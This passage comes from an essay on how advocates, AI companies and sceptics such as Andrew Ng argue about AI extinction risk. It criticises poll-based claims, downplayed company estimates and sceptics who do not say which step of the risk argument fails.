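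Finally, advocates should not cite poll majorities as evidence of the risk. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement released alongside a poll in which 30% of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. The poll is useful to lawmakers, who should know what voters want. But it is very weak evidence of whether superhuman AI would be dangerous, because most voters know about the danger only from the warnings it would be cited to support.

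### Companies and sceptics

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the obvious response when AI companies warn about their own products is to ask why they are racing to build them. A company that wants people to believe its warnings should answer that question, state its financial interest, and publish evidence that outsiders can check.

Companies may also be tempted to say less about the risk. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric a week after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The attack was a good reason to avoid inflammatory language, but a company can state a high estimate calmly. If its own researchers put the risk at 10%, dropping the figure because it frightens people would be misleading.

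Promises about AI's benefits need reasons and probabilities as much as warnings do. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm was looking for ways to build support for safety rules and called the script's arguments weak, so the AI industry could probably write a better script.

People who dismiss the risk as hype repeat themselves too. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the industry's 2023 warning "self-serving hype". The institute responded to that warning by reissuing a statement it had written two months earlier in reply to a different warning. The reasons the statement gave, such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, are good reasons to act on present harms,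 but they don't make extinction less likely. To show that extinction is less likely than claimed, a sceptic has to say which step in the argument for the risk fails.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey people to find whatever message will turn them against AI. His complaint is fair when a group uses a survey to choose which concerns it claims to have, but less fair when the group is testing which wording of its real concern people understand.

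Ng's letter also falls short of the standard it sets. He compares AI's critics to oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power, and says that when they argued AI could cause extinction, his community "beat it back". But he gives no reason to think the argument was wrong, and a message's popularity doesn't show whether it is true.
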